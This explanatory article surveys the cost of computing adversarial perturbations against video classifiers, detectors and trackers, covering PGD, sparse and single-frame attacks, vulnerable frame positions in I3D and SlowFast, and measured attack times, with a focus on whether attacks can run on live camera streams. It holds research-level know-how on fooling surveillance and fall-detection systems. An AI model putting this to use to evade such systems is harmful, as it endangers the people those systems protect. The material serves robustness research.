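# The computational cost of adversarial attacks on video models under real-time constraints

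## What is an attack on a video model, and what does real time mean for it?

An adversarial attack on a video model is a deliberate change to a video, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the machine-learning model give the wrong output. For example, a guard watching the video still sees somebody fall, but the model outputs "walk". Researchers first studied such attacks on single images and later extended them to video. Video models now detect falls in care homes, raise alarms from surveillance cameras and help cars interpret road scenes.

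A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds (the frame interval), but the standard way to find a change that fools the model repeats a calculation over many frames and takes seconds to minutes. It is hard to say whether this gap protects a live camera, partly because researchers use "real time" to mean three different things.

### What a video model takes in and puts out

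To a computer, a video is a block of numbers. *VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an array of size T × H × W × 3, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the height and width of each frame in pixels, and 3 is the number of color values (red, green and blue) per pixel. A model usually takes in a fixed number of frames at a time, called a clip. The classifier C3D, the target in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018), takes clips of 16 consecutive frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or 602,112 numbers. NVIDIA's *DeepStream 3D Action Recognition App*, a sample program for video streams, uses clips of 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 4.8 million numbers.

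A video model's output depends on the kind of model. A video classifier outputs a score for each class (NVIDIA's sample program has five: push, fall, walk, run, ride a bike), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. An object detector typically works on one frame at a time and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence; the system then discards boxes whose confidence is below some threshold. A tracker links those boxes over time and outputs a list of objects that keep their identities from frame to frame. As *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, the tracker predicts where each known object should now be, matches the new boxes to those predictions, opens a new track for any box left over, and drops objects that have been missing for too long.

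Surveillance systems usually combine these parts. Hiding a person from the detector in one frame may therefore achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity over time (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*).

### The perturbation, its budget and one step of PGD

The attacker's change to the clip is called the perturbation, written δ. It is an array of the same shape as the clip, and the attacker adds it to the clip value by value. A perturbation budget limits its size, usually by capping the change to any single value. A common cap is 8/255. Images store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value in every frame by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

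Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original input (for video, the clip), y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The attacker tries to find the perturbation in S that makes the model most wrong.

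Nobody can try them all. With a budget of 8/255 each number in the clip has up to 17 possible values, and a C3D clip has 602,112 numbers. Attackers therefore use the gradient, which gives, for each number in the clip, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget in one step along that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

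$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The index k counts the steps, and α is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every number moves by the same amount, up or down. The projection Π keeps the result within the budget.

For example, a colour value might start at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. The attacker runs the clip through the model, computes the loss and works backwards through the network to get the gradient. The attacker then raises the value to 102 if its gradient is positive or lowers it to 98 if negative, and updates every other number in the clip in the same way at the same time. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. The attacker continues because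 the gradient at each value depends on all the others, and a value that should have gone up at the start may need to come down later. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the steps can't run in parallel, which causes most of the trouble with speed.

Evidence that PGD is a reliable yardstick comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. From this they conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their images were small pictures of digits and everyday objects, so the experiment doesn't show how many steps a clip of several million numbers needs. In practice, researchers follow a convention. For *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark of 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks, Plinskiy,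 Gushchin and colleagues (2026) set the budget for attacks with access to the gradient at 8/255 and gave the iterative ones 20 steps, which they describe as standard values.

Their measure of success, the attack success rate, is also the common one. It counts only the videos that the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a model labels 80 of 100 videos correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80, the rate is 75%.

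### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Each submission is called a query. Some systems return a score for every class, so an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. Others return only the final label, so each query gives the attacker much less information.

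A transfer attack is another way to attack a closed model. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute (surrogate) model, uses full access to it to compute the perturbation, and applies the result to the target. This works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, so the attacker steps towards a lower loss for that label instead of a higher loss for the true one. Li and colleagues use "target class" differently, to mean the class of action that the attacker wants the model to fail to recognise, whatever it outputs instead.

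Attacks can also aim to cause delay. Gu and colleagues compute perturbations that fill the frame with phantom boxes, and in one street scene the number of boxes rose from 7 to 40. The detectors they attack take the same time however many boxes they output, but the tracker has more work because it must match every box to a track. Tang and colleagues attack models that answer questions about video, slowing them down by making their answers very long.

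Attacks also differ in how many frames they alter. NIST distinguishes dense attacks, which alter every frame, from sparse attacks, which alter only a small number of key frames.

### How a live system cuts up the stream

In a laboratory test, the whole video is available from the start. The VCR-Bench software, for example, decodes the file, picks clips from it by a fixed rule, scores each clip and combines the scores into one label for the video. A live stream has no end, so the system uses a sliding window. It takes the latest frames as a clip, scores them, moves forward by a set number of frames (the stride) and scores again.

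In NVIDIA's examples, with a stride of 1, the first clip starts with frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second with frames 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The program can also skip frames before it builds the clips. If it keeps every other frame and uses a stride of 2, the first clip starts with frames 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and the second with frames 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. A 32-frame clip built that way spans about two seconds of video at 30 frames per second, compared with about one second for 32 consecutive frames.

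Successive windows overlap, which makes the attacker's task harder. With 16-frame clips and a stride of 1, each frame appears in 16 clips, at a different position in each. The attacker may know the clip length but not the frame at which the system starts a clip. A perturbation computed for frames 1 to 16 can become much less effective if the system starts a clip at frame 9. Li and colleagues call this loss the boundary effect.

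Some systems also smooth their scores over time. Those that Li and colleagues describe plot a score curve for each class as the window moves, smooth the curves to remove noise, and only then decide which action is happening. The webcam program in MMAction2's *Demo*, part of an open-source toolkit for action recognition, can average the scores of the latest clips. Its published examples average five clips and show only labels that score above 0.2. With this average, one fooled clip shifts the result by a fifth as much as it would alone. *QVAD* (2026), which looks for unusual events, instead gives each frame the highest anomaly score from any window that contains it, and smooths afterwards. To hide an event from this system, an attacker would have to lower the score in every window that covers it. Under either method, the attack has to work over a run of clips, so a success rate measured on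 single clips will tend to overstate its effectiveness.

Smoothing delays the defender's scores. *STEP* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies from body poses, smooths each frame's score using scores from the period around it, so it can report the smoothed score only after a short delay. It computes the raw score from past frames and assigns it immediately.

### Three meanings of real time

In its oldest sense, "real time" describes the model's speed. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) defines a detector as real-time if it finishes one frame in less than the frame interval, which is 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. More hardware does not always help, because extra graphics processors raise the number of frames a system can handle per second but do not shorten the wait for any one result (*Chanakya*, 2021). *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) sets a looser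 requirement. The system may take any amount of time over a frame, but it must always hold a current estimate of the scene, and the test compares that estimate with the actual scene at the moment of the query. A slow detector loses points because its answer about frame 1 arrives when the camera is already at frame 3.

A real-time model also doesn't have to produce an output for every frame. The detector in *Accurate online action and gesture recognition system* (2025) takes up to 120 milliseconds and makes four or five decisions a second, which the paper describes as an acceptable rate for human actions.

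In its second meaning, real time is a deadline for the attacker, who must compute a perturbation for a specific video while it is running. The deadline is the frame interval if the attacker works frame by frame, or the stride times the frame interval if the attacker works clip by clip, which is about 267 milliseconds for a stride of 8. According to *ROOM* (2022), attacks that rely on iterative optimisation are too slow to meet these deadlines.

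The attacker may also lack information. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, consider someone who can see only the past of a stream and alter only its future. They write the perturbation at time t as

$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-d-1})$$

where g is the attacker's generator, the x's are the data points so far, and d is the delay for processing the data and emitting the change. An attacker who acts at the very beginning can still alter everything but has seen nothing. By the end the attacker has seen everything, and there is nothing left to alter. Gong and colleagues tested their scheme on voice commands, and their assumption is stricter than some video attacks need, since an intruder who can hold back a frame for a moment sees it before changing it. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds a different restriction. Its attacker has to succeed on a small number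 of items in a stream and must decide about each one as it passes, with no way to go back.

The third meaning is much easier to satisfy, because the attacker computes the perturbation in advance and only has to add or paste it into each frame in time. Li and colleagues work this way, as do Tang and colleagues, whose trained perturbation can be applied to unseen streams without further gradient computation. A perturbation meant to work on unseen videos is called universal. Its weakness is that it does not adapt to what is in front of the camera, as Gong and colleagues and *ROOM* both point out. Gu and colleagues describe their own universal version as generally weaker than the one they compute afresh for each frame.

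The papers' titles use "real-time" in different senses. In Li et al.'s title it describes the classifier under attack, while in Gong et al.'s it describes the attack. Li et al. do all the heavy computation beforehand, so a high success rate in their paper is not evidence that anyone can compute a perturbation between two frames. Access to the model also does not determine when the computation happens. Li et al., Gu et al. and Tang et al. all assume a white-box attacker, but their universal perturbations need no gradient while the stream runs.

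### Changing the stream or changing the scene

All of this assumes that the attacker has access to the pixels. Li and colleagues assume an intruder who intercepts the video on its way to the classifier, or who has installed malicious software that alters it. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) likewise assumes unauthorised access to the computer near the camera, or to the frames before they reach the model. Such an attacker can set every value in every frame, and a budget like 8/255 makes sense as a way to keep a human viewer from noticing the changes.

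An attacker without that access has to change the scene. NIST lists printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. Dela Cruz and colleagues add patterned clothing and, for thermal cameras, garments with heating elements. These changes have to survive printing, changing angles and light, and the camera's own processing. They are also limited differently, since a patch can be almost any colour but covers only part of the picture. Their timing is simpler because a printed shirt is a stored perturbation that nobody recomputes between frames, although the wearer of some heated garments can choose when to switch the pattern on.

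## Why does optimising a perturbation over many frames cost so much?

A colour frame of 112 by 112 pixels holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528. C3D's clip of 16 smaller frames therefore holds 602,112 numbers, and the clip of 32 larger frames in NVIDIA's sample program holds 4.8 million.

A white-box attack is slow mostly because it repeatedly runs a large model on an input of 4.8 million numbers. The number of variables alone does not make it slow, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. Attackers who have to estimate the gradient through queries, however, need more queries as the number of variables grows.

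### The cost as a product

The running time of an iterative attack is roughly

$$\text{time} \approx K \times P \times (t_{\text{forward}} + t_{\text{backward}})$$

K is the number of iterations and P is the number of times the attacker runs the model in each iteration. The bracketed term is the time for one forward pass, from the clip to the loss, plus one backward pass, from the loss to the gradient. The backward pass usually takes about as long as the forward pass or somewhat longer. The processor also has to keep the forward pass's intermediate results in memory because the backward pass needs them.

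Researchers choose K, and sometimes lower it just to save time. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computes perturbations on an openly available video model and applies them to systems built on top of it. For most tasks it uses 20 iterations with a step of 1/255. For temporal action detection, which finds when each action in a long video starts and ends, it uses only 4 iterations with a step of 2/255, citing computational efficiency. Four steps of that size are just enough to move a pixel value to the edge of the paper's 8/255 budget.

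The shorter attack still cut the mean average precision of a detector called ActionFormer from 50.40 to 0.12 (out of 100) on one dataset. Some attacks therefore need far fewer than the usual 20 iterations.

In plain PGD, P is 1. Attacks that have to transfer to another model often run the surrogate several times per iteration to get a steadier gradient. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compared the speed of nine attacks on images, and the three without these repeated runs were faster than the other six. For one video attack, taking five samples per iteration raises the running time from about 10 seconds to 44.

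P can also grow when the target averages its scores over many views of a video. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018) follows a common test procedure that takes 10 clips from a video, crops each clip in 3 places and averages the scores of the resulting 30 "views". Many earlier papers used more than 100. An attacker who wants the exact gradient of that average has to run the model on all 30 views, which takes 30 times as much computation as one view. The attacker avoids this extra computation against a live system that scores only the latest clip.

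### How a pass grows with the clip

Many video classifiers are 3D convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the height, width and time of the clip. Doubling the clip's length doubles the number of filter positions, and each position takes the same amount of computation, so the total computation roughly doubles.

The published figures for SlowFast show computation rising with the number of frames. The network has a Slow branch, which processes a few frames in detail, and a Fast branch, which processes more frames in much less detail. One of the larger versions needs 106 billion multiply-add operations per view with 8 frames in the Slow branch and 213 billion with 16. The computation per frame also depends on the design. In a smaller version, the Slow branch alone needs 27.3 billion operations and the Fast branch alone 6.4 billion, even though the Fast branch takes in more frames.

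*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) times an attack on a model that runs an image network on each frame and feeds the results into a recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame. Computing the perturbation on 40 frames took 2.853 seconds per iteration, compared with 1.367 seconds on 20 frames, 0.612 on 10, 0.346 on 5 and 0.0947 on one. That is about 0.07 seconds per frame, except in the single-frame case. At this rate, 20 iterations on 40 frames would take 57 seconds.

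The amount of computation can grow faster than this in transformers, the other main family of video models. Transformers cut each frame into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. They then use a mechanism called attention to compare tokens and mix their contents. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, a transformer that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels therefore gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, and the standard 8-frame clip gives 1,568.

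The simplest design is joint space-time attention, in which every token is compared with every token in the clip. With N patches per frame and F frames, each patch needs NF + 1 comparisons (the extra one is with a special token that collects information for the final label). Bertasius and colleagues' preferred design, divided attention, compares each patch first with the patches at the same place in other frames and then with the other patches in its own frame. That takes N + F + 2 comparisons. Multiplying by the number of patches gives the totals for one round of attention:

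| Frames in the clip | Tokens | Comparisons, joint attention | Comparisons, divided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,568 | 2.5 million | 0.32 million |
| 16 | 3,136 | 9.8 million | 0.67 million |
| 32 | 6,272 | 39.3 million | 1.44 million |

Going from 8 to 32 frames multiplies the comparisons by 16 under joint attention and by about 4.5 under divided attention. In Bertasius and colleagues' experiments, joint attention ran out of GPU memory at 32 frames. *VideoSEMA* (2026), which proposes a kind of attention that needs less computation, describes joint attention as prohibitively demanding and rare in large video models.

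Comparisons are only part of a transformer's work, so the total cost grows more slowly than the joint column suggests. A standard transformer layer with n tokens of d numbers each needs roughly

$$12\,n\,d^2 + 2\,n^2 d$$

multiply-adds. The first term covers the work on each token separately and the second covers comparing and mixing pairs of tokens. *ViViT* (2021) tested several transformer designs on 32-frame clips. Its joint version has 12 layers and d = 768, and each token covers a patch across two frames, so n is 16 × 196 = 3,136. The formula gives about 22 billion operations per layer for the first term and 15 billion for the second, or 448 billion over the 12 layers. The paper reports 455.2 billion, so the rough formula comes close. With 64 frames the first term would double and the second would quadruple, for a total of about 1,260 billion. Doubling the clip would therefore multiply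 the cost by 2.8.

Model designers also have strong reasons to avoid this growth, and attackers benefit when they do. Another version of *ViViT* processes each time step separately, then combines the results with a small second transformer. A forward pass requires 284.4 billion operations, 38% fewer than the joint version, and takes 17.4 milliseconds on Google's TPU-v3 chip, 70% less than the joint version's 58.9 milliseconds. Operation counts are therefore only a rough guide to running time. Accuracy on Kinetics-400, a large collection of YouTube videos of human actions, is 78.8%, compared with 80.0% for the joint version.

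If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, one step of PGD would take about 35 milliseconds against the faster version and 118 milliseconds against the joint one. On that hardware, even one step would take longer than a frame interval of 33.3 milliseconds. Twenty steps would take 0.7 and 2.4 seconds, respectively.

### Why the attacker can't solve each frame separately

Attacking each frame as a separate image would suit a live attacker, who could work on one frame while the camera recorded the next, or divide the frames among several processors. It is also the obvious way to extend an image attack to video, and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) calls it a "naive application" of image-level attacks.

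It would work perfectly if the model scored each frame by itself and added up the scores, because the attacker could then maximise each part of the sum independently. But a video model usually mixes the frames before it produces a score. The loss is a single function of all the altered frames,

$$L(x_1 + \delta_1,\; x_2 + \delta_2,\; \ldots,\; x_T + \delta_T)$$

where the subscripts number the frames, and the best change to frame 3 depends on the changes to frames 1, 2 and 4. The attacker therefore has to search for all of them together, which is called joint optimisation.

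Mixing the frames can take very little computation. When *ViViT* replaced its second transformer with a plain average over time steps, the forward pass took 17.3 milliseconds instead of 17.4. A defender can therefore make the frames depend on each other with almost no extra computation, and the attacker can then no longer treat them separately.

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, show what can go wrong with separate solutions. They use perturbations to stop people from using someone else's videos to generate fake ones. They target an encoder that compresses several frames into each part of its output, and measure success by how badly a decoder reconstructs the video from that output.

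A perturbation optimised for a single image made its reconstruction nearly black. When a perturbation was optimised in the same way for each frame of a video, the reconstruction was damaged at first but gradually recovered in later frames. The proposed explanation is that the encoder combines each frame with the frames before it, and a change that strongly affects one frame alone can have a weak effect on the combination. The effect is weaker in later frames because they are combined with more earlier frames.

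Running PGD on a 25-frame video as a whole protected every frame, but the protection largely disappeared when the video was cut to its last 9 frames. This resembles the boundary effect in a live stream. Joint optimisation can therefore fit a perturbation so closely to one sequence that it fails on a slightly different one. Because the encoder is not an action classifier, these results show how mixing weakens separate solutions, but not how much less often an attack on a surveillance classifier would succeed.

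Perturbations optimised separately for each frame also flicker, because nothing ties the change in one frame to the change in the next. A pixel might go up by 8 levels in one frame and down by 8 in the next, and averaging the two frames would then remove the change completely. Huang and colleagues tried seven operations of this kind, including frame averaging and frame interpolation, and each erased almost all of a separately optimised perturbation. Perturbations that stayed similar from frame to frame survived much better.

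How much this matters probably depends on what the model has to recognise. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer that never compares one frame with another. On Kinetics-400 it reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the version with divided attention. On Something-Something-V2, where motion matters more, it reached 36.6%, compared with 59.5% for divided attention. A single frame of a Kinetics video is often enough to identify the action, so attacks that work frame by frame may lose less effectiveness there than on tasks such as distinguishing a fall from sitting down.

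### Choosing which frames and regions to change

An attacker may want to alter only a few key frames, to make the change harder to notice or to reduce the work. The attacker must then choose which frames to alter. Each of the video's M frames can be altered or left unchanged, so there are up to 2^M possible choices, which is 65,536 for 16 frames and about 4.3 billion for 32.

Choosing a region within each frame makes the search even larger. Wei, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, divide each frame into D patches and pick one per frame, which gives D^M combinations for M frames. With 16 patches and 16 frames, that is 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing one combination every millisecond would take about 585 million years. If the attacker can also leave a frame unchanged, there are 17 options per frame and about 4.9 ×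 10^19 combinations.

The best region also depends on which frames the attacker has picked, so picking the frames first and the regions afterwards can miss the best combination. The gradient helps less than usual because it gives the effect of a small change to a pixel value, whereas including or excluding a frame is a yes-or-no decision.

A fixed limit on the number of key frames shrinks the search considerably, but there are still 1,820 ways to choose 4 frames out of 16. Comparing them properly would mean running a separate attack for each one, which would take about an hour at two seconds per attack. In practice, attackers choose frames using rules of thumb, penalties that push most frames' changes towards zero, or a second model trained to make the choice.

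Altering fewer frames does not necessarily make each iteration faster. If the model mixes frames starting in its first layers, it must still process the whole clip at every iteration, including the unaltered frames. Wei, Zhu and Su made each iteration faster by computing the perturbation on a shortened video and then putting the altered frames back into the full one. Altering fewer frames helps more directly against a closed model, because the attacker has fewer variables and so needs fewer queries to estimate the gradient.

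### Measured times across 19 models

The broadest recent timings come from VCR-Bench. Plinskiy and colleagues randomly selected 100 videos from Kinetics-400 and ran the attacks on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Iterative attacks ran for 20 iterations in the white-box setting and 200 in the black-box setting. Their summary gives the average time per video for 19 of the 30 models, and the median of these averages is about 13 seconds. The table shows seven of the models, with the time per iteration calculated from the other two columns.

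| Model | Mean iterations | Mean seconds per video | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 13.30 | 2.26 | 0.17 |
| TSN | 16.22 | 4.25 | 0.26 |
| ActionCLIP | 20.00 | 6.64 | 0.33 |
| VideoMAE | 11.37 | 13.09 | 1.15 |
| MViTv2 | 11.98 | 21.12 | 1.76 |
| Video Swin | 13.52 | 31.55 | 2.33 |
| ONE-PEACE | 14.64 | 35.74 | 2.44 |

ONE-PEACE, the slowest model, takes almost 16 times as long as TimeSformer, the fastest. It needs only about 10% more iterations, so nearly all the difference is in the time per iteration.

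At 30 frames per second, 2.26 seconds is about 68 frame intervals and 35.74 seconds is about 1,072. The fastest average is shorter than the roughly 10 seconds a Kinetics video lasts, but the benchmark doesn't show that the attack could keep up with a camera, because the attacker has the whole video before starting.

Each of these averages combines all the attacks run against that model, though an attacker would want separate figures. The attacks range from simple gradient steps to methods that also try to limit the visible change, and some may need extra computation at every step. The runs are targeted, which usually makes them harder than untargeted ones. They are also adaptive, so if a defence sits in front of the model, the attacker includes it in the calculation and has to run it too. None of the 19 models has a mean above 20 iterations, so most of the runs are probably white-box.

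Early stopping also affects the averages. An attack can end as soon as it meets its stopping condition, so a model that is easy to fool may seem to need little computation to attack. But attacks on ActionCLIP average exactly 20 iterations even though 72% of them succeed, which suggests that they did not stop early. A low success rate can also mean that the attack ran out of iterations, and Plinskiy and colleagues recommend using the running time to check for this.

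A model's size does not reliably predict its speed. *ViViT* reports two versions with the same number of parameters, 88.9 million, but one takes 58.9 milliseconds per forward pass and the other takes 22.9. A third version takes only 17.4 milliseconds, although it is larger than both, with 115.1 million parameters. A model reuses its parameters for every patch or position in the clip, so the number of frames, the resolution and the way the model mixes frames can affect speed more than the number of parameters does. The models in the table do not all receive the same input, because VCR-Bench lets each model keep its own preprocessing.

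Which of two models needs more computation can depend on how many views of each video are counted. Bertasius and colleagues report 0.59 trillion operations per video for TimeSformer, which has 121.4 million parameters, and 1.97 trillion for a version of SlowFast with 34.6 million. They count 3 views per video for TimeSformer and 30 for SlowFast, so a single view takes about 197 billion operations with TimeSformer and about 66 billion with SlowFast. An attacker who has to fool only one view therefore needs less arithmetic against SlowFast.

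Reducing the number of operations may not reduce the running time. On the same eight GPUs, a SlowFast model took 14.88 hours to label 20,000 videos, while a long-clip version of TimeSformer with a similar operation count took 2.6 hours. To predict how long an attack will take, the attacker has to time a forward and backward pass on the actual model, with the clip length and hardware the attack will use.

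## How much work can be saved when the model's gradients are available?

An attacker who can compute gradients runs K iterations, each with P forward and backward passes through the model. To save time, the attacker has to lower K or P or make each pass faster. Most researchers have instead tried to reduce the number of values in the perturbation, by altering fewer frames or by adding the same change to every frame. Whether this also reduces the running time depends on how the model combines information across frames.

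### Altering a few frames of a recurrent model

The idea of altering only a few frames comes from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, the 2018 paper whose timings appear above. Wei and colleagues describe their method as the first white-box attack on video. For a single video, and in the notation used so far, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_{2,1} \;-\; L(\theta,\; x + M\cdot\delta,\; y), \qquad \lVert \delta\rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \delta_t\rVert_2$$

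The first term penalises the size of the perturbation, with a weight set by the constant λ, and the second rewards a high loss. The ℓ2,1 norm measures the size of the change in each frame separately and adds up the results, which favours leaving whole frames untouched. Suppose the changes to two frames have sizes 3 and 4. The ordinary ℓ2 norm of the pair is 5 and the ℓ2,1 norm is 7. If the attacker instead changes only one frame, by 5, both norms are 5. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty would therefore be the same in both cases, while the ℓ2,1 penalty is lower when only one frame is changed.

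The temporal mask M is 1 for frames the attacker may alter and 0 for the rest. It guarantees that some frames stay clean, which the penalty only encourages.

The recurrent network in the models that Wei and colleagues attacked keeps a memory h. It updates h at every frame from the previous memory and the image network's output c for the new frame:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1},\, c_t)$$

A change to frame 1 alters h₁, which alters h₂ and every later state, even if the later frames are clean. In the paper's examples, the models mislabelled frames long after the perturbation had ended. But the effect fades. In one video with only the first eight frames altered, the model labelled the last four frames correctly.

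The table gives the results on 40-frame videos from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of action. The third column is the mean absolute change per pixel, which the paper uses to measure visibility.

| Frames altered | Videos fooled | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering eight frames worked as well as altering all 40. Altering only one frame failed on two videos in five. The visibility score was then 28 times as high as with 40 frames, although Wei and colleagues still judged the change imperceptible.

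These success rates come from attacks that used the mask, which still send all 40 frames through the model at every iteration. The times per iteration given earlier, from 2.853 seconds for 40 frames to 0.0947 for one, are for attacks computed on only the first N frames, so the 0.0947-second figure does not apply to the attack with the 59.7% success rate.

With N = 20, the shortened attack fooled two kinds of recurrent network with long memories, LSTM and GRU, on 100% of videos, and a simpler recurrent network on 95.2%. It halved the time per iteration without lowering the success rate against LSTM and GRU. It uses the ordinary ℓ2 penalty because the ℓ2,1 penalty tends to leave the last of the N frames clean, so less of the effect carries over into the rest of the video.

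Even with its time halved, the attack is far too slow for a live camera. One iteration on 20 frames took 1.367 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 41 frames in that time.

### Does the saving survive without a memory?

Wei and colleagues also attacked a version of their model that averages the features of all frames and has no memory. The shortened attack fooled it on 87.3% of videos. Perturbations transferred from the recurrent networks fooled it on only 67% to 77%.

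In some newer video models, the effect of changing an early frame fades quickly. *Immune2V* (2026) describes how to alter a photograph so that video generators can't animate it properly. In the generator it targets, each part of the internal representation of the video depends only on past frames of the input. A standard attack corrupted the first part, but the generated video soon returned to normal. The gradient faded in the same way, so the optimisation concentrated on the first moments of the video.

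Action classifiers without a memory turn out to be easy to fool through one frame, provided that the attacker picks the right one. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, introduced an attack called DeepSAVA, which adds noise to a frame and also shifts its pixels slightly. They altered one frame out of 40 and allowed up to 100 iterations. One of their targets was I3D, a 3D convolutional network. The success rates on UCF101 were:

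| Change to one frame | Image network + LSTM | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, first frame | 52.8% | 10.1% |
| Pixel shifts, first frame | 55.3% | 30.0% |
| Both, first frame | 56.2% | 47.6% |
| Both, frame chosen by search | 57.2% | 99.9% |

The first row shows Wei and colleagues' attack. Its 52.8% is close to the 59.7% they reported, but the attack almost always failed on I3D. Choosing the frame doubled the success rate on I3D but made little difference on the recurrent model, where the search usually picked an early frame anyway.

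In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain why the choice of frame matters so much. They attacked each frame position separately in 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. In I3D, the weak positions were every fourth frame from 3 to 31. The network's first two layers together move forward four frames at a time. The first layer's filters span five frames, but more than half of their weight falls on the fifth, so the network relies heavily on one frame in four.

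SlowFast is more vulnerable at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, which are exactly the frames that both of its branches read. A third network, ir-CSN, does not skip frames in its first layers and is about equally vulnerable at every frame. Skipping frames saves computation, but it can make a few frames unusually important.

Using 30 iterations of a method much like PGD on the weakest frame of each model, Hwang and colleagues obtained these success rates:

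| Budget | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

Their version of Wei and colleagues' attack fooled I3D on 81% of videos, compared with 10% in Mu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Mu and colleagues attacked only the first frame, which is not one of I3D's weak positions. The two tests also used different videos and clip lengths.

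*SVASTIN* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested Wei and colleagues' attack and DeepSAVA against MViT, a video transformer, and counted a success only if the model gave a chosen wrong label with more than 90% confidence. Both attacks succeeded on all 400 Kinetics videos. This shows that the ℓ2,1 penalty works beyond recurrent models, but the test did not limit the attacks to a single frame.

### The cost of finding the right frame

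DeepSAVA chooses which frame to attack by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a long time. It attacks one candidate frame, records the loss, and uses the results so far to pick the next candidate. An extended version of *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* reports that this takes 16.1 seconds per video, compared with 70.4 seconds for trying every frame. Both methods fooled the same share of videos. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 483 frames in 16.1 seconds.

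The search can still reduce the total time, because a well-chosen frame needs fewer iterations. Mu and colleagues ran each attack on I3D with the same ℓ2,1-norm budget and a limit of 500 iterations. Wei and colleagues' attack took 8,019 seconds in total over the test videos and succeeded on 40.5% of them. DeepSAVA without the search took 2,629 seconds and succeeded on 48.1%, and with the search it took 1,536 seconds and succeeded on 88.6%.

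The search doesn't always save time. Under a strict limit on visible change, DeepSAVA took 1,424 seconds with the search and 1,285 without it, though the search raised its success rate from 16.6% to 35.4%.

Hwang and colleagues' results suggest an approach that takes much less computation. The weak positions depend mostly on the model and barely on the video, so the attacker can find them once, in advance. Random noise was enough to reveal the weakest frame, and 100 clips were sufficient. Trying 32 positions on 100 clips takes 3,200 forward passes and no backward passes. After that, choosing a frame for a new video takes no further computation.

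This approach assumes that the attacker knows where each clip starts. In a live stream with a stride of 1, a frame that is 31st in one window is 30th in the next. Against a closed model, searching for frames to attack also uses queries. The attacker may rank frames by a score, as in an earlier attack that *TenAd* (2025) describes, or train a second model by reinforcement learning to choose them, but both methods require queries.

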